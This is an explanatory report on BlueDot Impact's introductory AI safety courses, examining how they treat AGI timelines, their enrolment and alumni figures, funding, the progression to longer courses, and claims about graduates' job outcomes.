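In 2025 BlueDot Impact promised that the course would explain why very powerful AI "could arrive this decade". Its late-2026 opening goes further, telling learners that people seem to be "on the cusp" of creating machines more intelligent than themselves in most respects. Events in between justify some of that confidence, but several of the opening questions take the outcome for granted, such as how to govern societies with "billions of human-level AIs".

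In an explainer also released as a podcast, BlueDot Impact called the timing of AGI "a subject of live debate" and gave estimates from a couple of years to more than two decades. No lesson in the self-paced course is named after this debate, but "The huge bet on AGI" may touch on it, since the word "bet" implies a risk of failure.

BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course covers this more fully. One lesson, *Will AI progress accelerate even faster?*, includes a reading on why people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. Another is about finding common ground between AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, and AI as Normal Technology, a view in which change is much more gradual. That lesson's optional readings include a case for AGI being several decades away and an argument that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, is implausible. A newer contents list for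 the course also includes a lesson called "Examining the objections".

This order is defensible, because a beginner needs to know what AGI is before a dispute about its timing makes sense, and 90 minutes is short. But beginners are also the least able to think of the objections themselves, and most applicants to AGI Strategy don't get in. BlueDot could summarize the disagreement in one five-minute lesson, and its podcast explainer already contains most of the material.

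## How many people has it reached, and what does it do for the field?

BlueDot seems never to have published an enrolment or completion figure for either introductory course. The only public number for the five-day course is the 20 places Ang advertised for each run, and the number of runs is unknown. If a full run had started every week from December 2024 to the end of April 2025, the course would have reached a little over 400 people, but the real total is probably lower. In the same advertisement, Ang mentioned a community of more than 2,000 people, but this included people from all of BlueDot's AI safety courses.

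BlueDot Impact's only indication of how many people have taken the self-paced course is the phrase "Join thousands who care". This isn't a count of learners, because it describes a community and BlueDot used the same phrase when the course took two hours. BlueDot could probably produce a count, since its website saves learners' progress and gives them certificates.

### What do BlueDot's totals count?

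BlueDot Impact publishes totals for all its courses together. It says its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and that it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. These figures add up to 4,800, which fits the total of about 5,000 it gave in mid-2025. However, BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, from around the start of 2024, reports over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses, while the yearly figures up to then add up to only 1,300.

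The table lists the later totals with the best available date for each.

| Where BlueDot gave the figure | Date | People | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for new courses | Mid-2025 | About 5,000 trained | Not given |
| Post on starting new organisations | Autumn 2025 | Not given | $34M |
| Promotional copy of the self-paced course's page | Undated, from the two-hour version | 6,000+ trained, 8,000+ alumni | $34M |
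| Home page | Online on 20 March 2026 | 6,000+ alumni | Not given |
| Advice for AGI Strategy applicants | 26 April 2026 | 8,000+ in the community | Not given |
| Profile on a jobs site | Undated | 7,000+ trained | Not given |
| Summary of the organisation | Online in mid-2026 | 5,000+ trained | $35M |
| Self-paced course's page | Undated, from the 90-minute version | 10,000+ trained | $71M |
| Self-paced course's page, newer version | December 2026 | 10,000+ trained | $73.5M |
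| AGI Strategy page | Late 2026 | 10,000+ alumni, 12,000 trained | Not given |

Some of these figures were out of date while they were still online. The summary online in mid-2026 gave a lower total than the home page had in March, so the totals don't show how fast BlueDot grew from month to month.

Two of the pages each give two different totals, most likely because BlueDot updated one number and forgot the other. A wider definition of "alumni" than people trained wouldn't explain the difference, because the alumni figure should then be larger on both pages, and it is smaller on the AGI Strategy page. The totals don't strictly contradict each other, since "over 6,000" could include 8,000.

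These totals probably exclude self-paced learners. BlueDot Impact describes its courses as "cohort-based" and then says that over 10,000 people "have taken them". Cohorts alone could also account for the growth from 5,000 to 10,000 between mid-2025 and November 2026. That would take roughly 40 groups of eight every month, which is a lot but plausible for an organisation that runs many groups across time zones. If the totals do exclude self-paced learners, the people who took the self-paced course are additional to the 10,000, and there could be very many or very few of them.

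### Who pays for it?

Until late 2025, most of BlueDot's funding came through one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. It recommended about $389,000 in June 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*, which copies the grantmaker's record. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* lists the next grant as about $5 million over two years, but the copy in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists it as $2.5 million and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. The largest grant was $25.6 million over three years. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, also lists this grant.

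These three grants come to between $28.5 million and $31 million, or 84% to 91% of the $34 million BlueDot had raised by autumn 2025. The amount raised then more than doubled in about a year. BlueDot gives the new total without naming the donors.

The three grants were for general support, so an outsider can't work out what either introductory course cost. BlueDot has also given away $12.6 million so far. It has grown from five staff in autumn 2025 to 20 and plans to have 50 within a year.

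### Where does the self-paced course lead?

BlueDot Impact tells people who are completely new to AI safety to start with the 90-minute course. The route from there runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI Strategy, which takes 25 hours.
2. A specialised course in technical AI safety (30 hours), the governance of advanced AI (25 hours) or biosecurity (30 hours).
3. For people who can code, a 30-hour project with weekly mentoring from an expert.
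4. In-person programmes, grants and jobs.

The self-paced course doesn't fully prepare people for the technical course. BlueDot Impact says the technical course requires a basic understanding of how developers train language models, but the self-paced course no longer has a lesson on how AI systems work.

For each of AGI Strategy's five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing and then two hours in discussion. The late-2026 reading list in AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* still includes Cotra's and Christiano's pieces from the five-day course. In the version shown in BlueDot Impact's *What future do you want?*, the fourth unit covered layers of defence: preventing the training of dangerous AI, constraining what AI can do, and withstanding the damage if those fail. By November 2026, it instead covered complete plans for getting through the arrival of AGI, especially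 "AI 2040: Plan A", and criticisms of those plans.

BlueDot Impact wants applicants who are already acting on their interest, for example by applying for jobs, building things or talking to people in the field. It asks them whether they will act fully on the course within six months. It considers "apply for fellowships" too vague a plan and sees that line in dozens of applications every round. Finishing the self-paced course can help a beginner write a better application, but it doesn't show that they are already taking action, which BlueDot cares about most.

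Ang (2026), in *What even is a generalist?*, suggests that newcomers without deep expertise start with about 100 hours of serious engagement with the field. AGI Strategy covers a quarter of that, and the self-paced course 1.5%. Other organisations give weight to BlueDot's longer courses. The *Canadian AI Policy Course*, for example, accepts BlueDot's governance course as the minimum background. No similar arrangement is known for the self-paced course.

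For people further along, BlueDot Impact offers funding of up to $20,000 for small projects and between $20,000 and $200,000 for changing careers, founding organisations or explaining AI risks to the public. It also offers a five-day "Incubator Week" in San Francisco for technically serious people with projects to build. The *Opportunities Board* listed its deadline as 14 August 2026.

### Promotion and local versions

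At the start of 2023 BlueDot did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. It now advertises and, according to its site's cookie notice, uses optional cookies to help "measure ads and link visits to applications". It has also made copies of the self-paced course's page with the names of YouTube channels in their web addresses. One copy opens straight into the first lesson. Organisations usually use such addresses to track which channel viewers came from. The addresses don't show that BlueDot paid the channels, and no public evidence of a paid sponsorship has turned up.

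BlueDot funds people who make videos and other media about AI safety. In BlueDot Impact's *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see*, from July 2026, Ang reported over $200,000 in such grants in six months and hoped to triple that by the end of the year. She recommended the self-paced course to creators as a first resource. A creator who passes that recommendation on could bring in far more learners than a job board can, though a grant to a creator isn't an advertisement for the course.

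Originally, people who finished the course received a certificate and a chance to meet other learners. At the 2025 launch of BlueDot Impact's online community, learners could look around and meet one another. The number who attended is unknown.

Other groups have added discussion back to the course. AI Safety UAE ran an in-person version in Dubai, based on BlueDot Impact's self-paced course. It was open to people with no technical background. AGI Strategy has more of these adaptations. AI Safety Montréal is running it for 10 to 12 people on five Monday evenings in November and December 2026, and *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government* adapts it for state and local officials. Ang recommends weekly reading groups on courses like AGI Strategy as a way to start a local AI safety group.

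In early 2024, before either introductory course existed, BlueDot Impact estimated that over 100 local groups were using its materials. BlueDot probably doesn't count these groups' members among the people it has trained, because they never apply to it. The Montréal group says its course isn't an official BlueDot course.

### Why have a course for everyone?

In its 2025 plan, BlueDot Impact argued that any single safeguard against dangerous AI may fail, so society needs several independent ones, as a nuclear reactor does. Together these would need many kinds of specialists, including treaty negotiators, chip security experts, crisis responders, economists and philosophers. Most people with those skills have never worked on AI, and few would apply for a 25-hour course on a subject they know little about. BlueDot doesn't make this last point itself, but it is the natural argument for a short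 course that anyone can start at once.

The case also rests on how many people the field needs. In autumn 2025 BlueDot Impact put the number of people working full time on AI safety at about 2,000 and said it needed to reach 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. It didn't explain how it arrived at 100,000. In an interview BlueDot published in October 2026, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimated the current workforce at "two to three thousand". The 10,000 people BlueDot has trained would make up a tenth of the target if they all went to work in the field.

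Whether the self-paced course helps with this depends on how many learners go on to something else. BlueDot hasn't published how many apply to AGI Strategy, or whether they get in more often than other applicants. It may well have some of this data, because its cookies link visits to applications.

### Do graduates get jobs?

BlueDot says on its home page that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course." This figure is for its courses in general, and BlueDot gives no source, definition or method. It is unclear whether the 25% is a share of everyone who finished or only of those who answered a survey. BlueDot gave the same figure in March 2026, when it claimed 6,000 alumni, and in November, when it claimed 10,000, so it may not have recalculated the percentage.

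BlueDot made a similar claim earlier, in mid-2025, when it said that around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 graduates (about 20%) were in "high-impact jobs". Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, an event announcement, repeats these numbers but adds no independent evidence.

"Impactful" seems to have a broad meaning here. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, about as many people as Erwan thinks work full time on making AI go well, and BlueDot's graduates can't plausibly be nearly the whole field. The 10,000 includes people who studied biosecurity, didn't finish a course, or finished one within the last six months, which explains some of the discrepancy. But many of the roles are probably outside what BlueDot itself would count as full-time AI safety work.

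A graduate's job at a well-known organisation is also weak evidence that a course led to the job. BlueDot Impact says hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, but some may have worked there before taking a course. In *Who we are*, BlueDot said its graduates included people at major AI companies and that it made its courses part-time because it expected the most skilled people to have demanding jobs.

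BlueDot can cause some hires, since it has worked with recruiters at partner organisations to identify promising graduates. But the size of the effect is hard to measure, because BlueDot chooses people who are already applying for jobs and meeting people in the field, and many of them would have found a role without it. Similarly, the self-paced students who go on to careers in AI safety are likely to be those who were most interested beforehand.

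BlueDot could get a better estimate by using its own records to compare the AGI Strategy applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly turned down. The two groups should be fairly alike, so a difference in how many had relevant jobs a year later would be some evidence of the course's effect. The reading materials are free online, so the comparison would mostly measure the value of the discussions, contacts and support. A similar test of the self-paced course would be harder because BlueDot doesn't turn anyone away from it.

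### Does the route favour one view of AI?

The five-day course's core readings included little that argued against the idea that powerful AI is coming, and AGI Strategy seems to have kept some of that slant. The core readings that AI Safety Montréal lists include "The case for AGI by 2030", the AI 2027 scenario and two essays by Karnofsky. In the fourth unit, participants read two critiques of "AI 2040: Plan A" and a comparison with rival plans, but the disagreement there is mainly about how to handle AGI. The case that AGI is decades away has appeared among the optional readings.

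BlueDot openly tells applicants some of what AGI Strategy leaves out. It says the course is "not an AI ethics course" and doesn't cover biased hiring software or the full range of AI's present effects on society, and it points people who want those subjects to other courses. Limiting the scope this way is fair, since 25 hours can't hold everything. But limited time would be a weaker reason to neglect the case that AGI will come late, because a person deciding whether to change careers needs to know how strong that case is.

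A narrow reading list can also make fewer people feel welcome. Li-Lian Ang went on Into AI Safety in 2025 to discuss elitism, exclusion and echo chambers in AI safety, and BlueDot's efforts to reduce them. The host, Jacob Haimes, had worked for BlueDot as a facilitator. A course with no application can let in people whom a selective one would miss, but it can't do much about an echo chamber if learners never hear from anyone who disagrees.

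### Does the field need more beginners?

People in the field often describe a shortage of experienced people rather than of newcomers. When BlueDot Impact asked more than ten AI safety organisations about hiring, its main finding was that they most needed "people who can hit the ground running". *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a similar shortage in grantmaking. Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. These shortages can exist alongside a surplus of beginners, because a small organisation may have nobody free to train them.

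Ang points out that most fellowships are for researchers and policy specialists, and only a handful are for people such as managers, recruiters and founders. A beginner persuaded to help by the self-paced course could therefore find few programmes to join next.

BlueDot accepts much of this. Its profile on the jobs site says "training alone isn't enough", which is why it also offers grants and helps people start organisations. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve instead of from the jobs that are open. That could ease the shortage of jobs if some newcomers start organisations that hire others. By autumn 2025, AGI Strategy had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures or projects, and BlueDot had made $130,000 in grants for work on AI insurance and the security of critical infrastructure. But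 those founders were already unusually experienced, so their example is weak evidence of what a typical beginner can do.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, said in BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories* that the programme had grown from 15 participants to 175 and planned another tenfold increase. He also said the field badly needs "amplifiers", people who can connect technical work with operations and strategy.

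The self-paced course may be most useful for experienced people from other fields. Ang notes that most AI safety organisations have fewer than 20 staff and are under five years old, so hardly anyone in the field has learned how to expand a company or recruit senior people, and those skills have to come from outside. In her view, these specialists first need to become convinced that the problem matters, and 90 minutes could be enough to start that. A new graduate who finishes the same course is also convinced, but still has most of the first 100 hours ahead.
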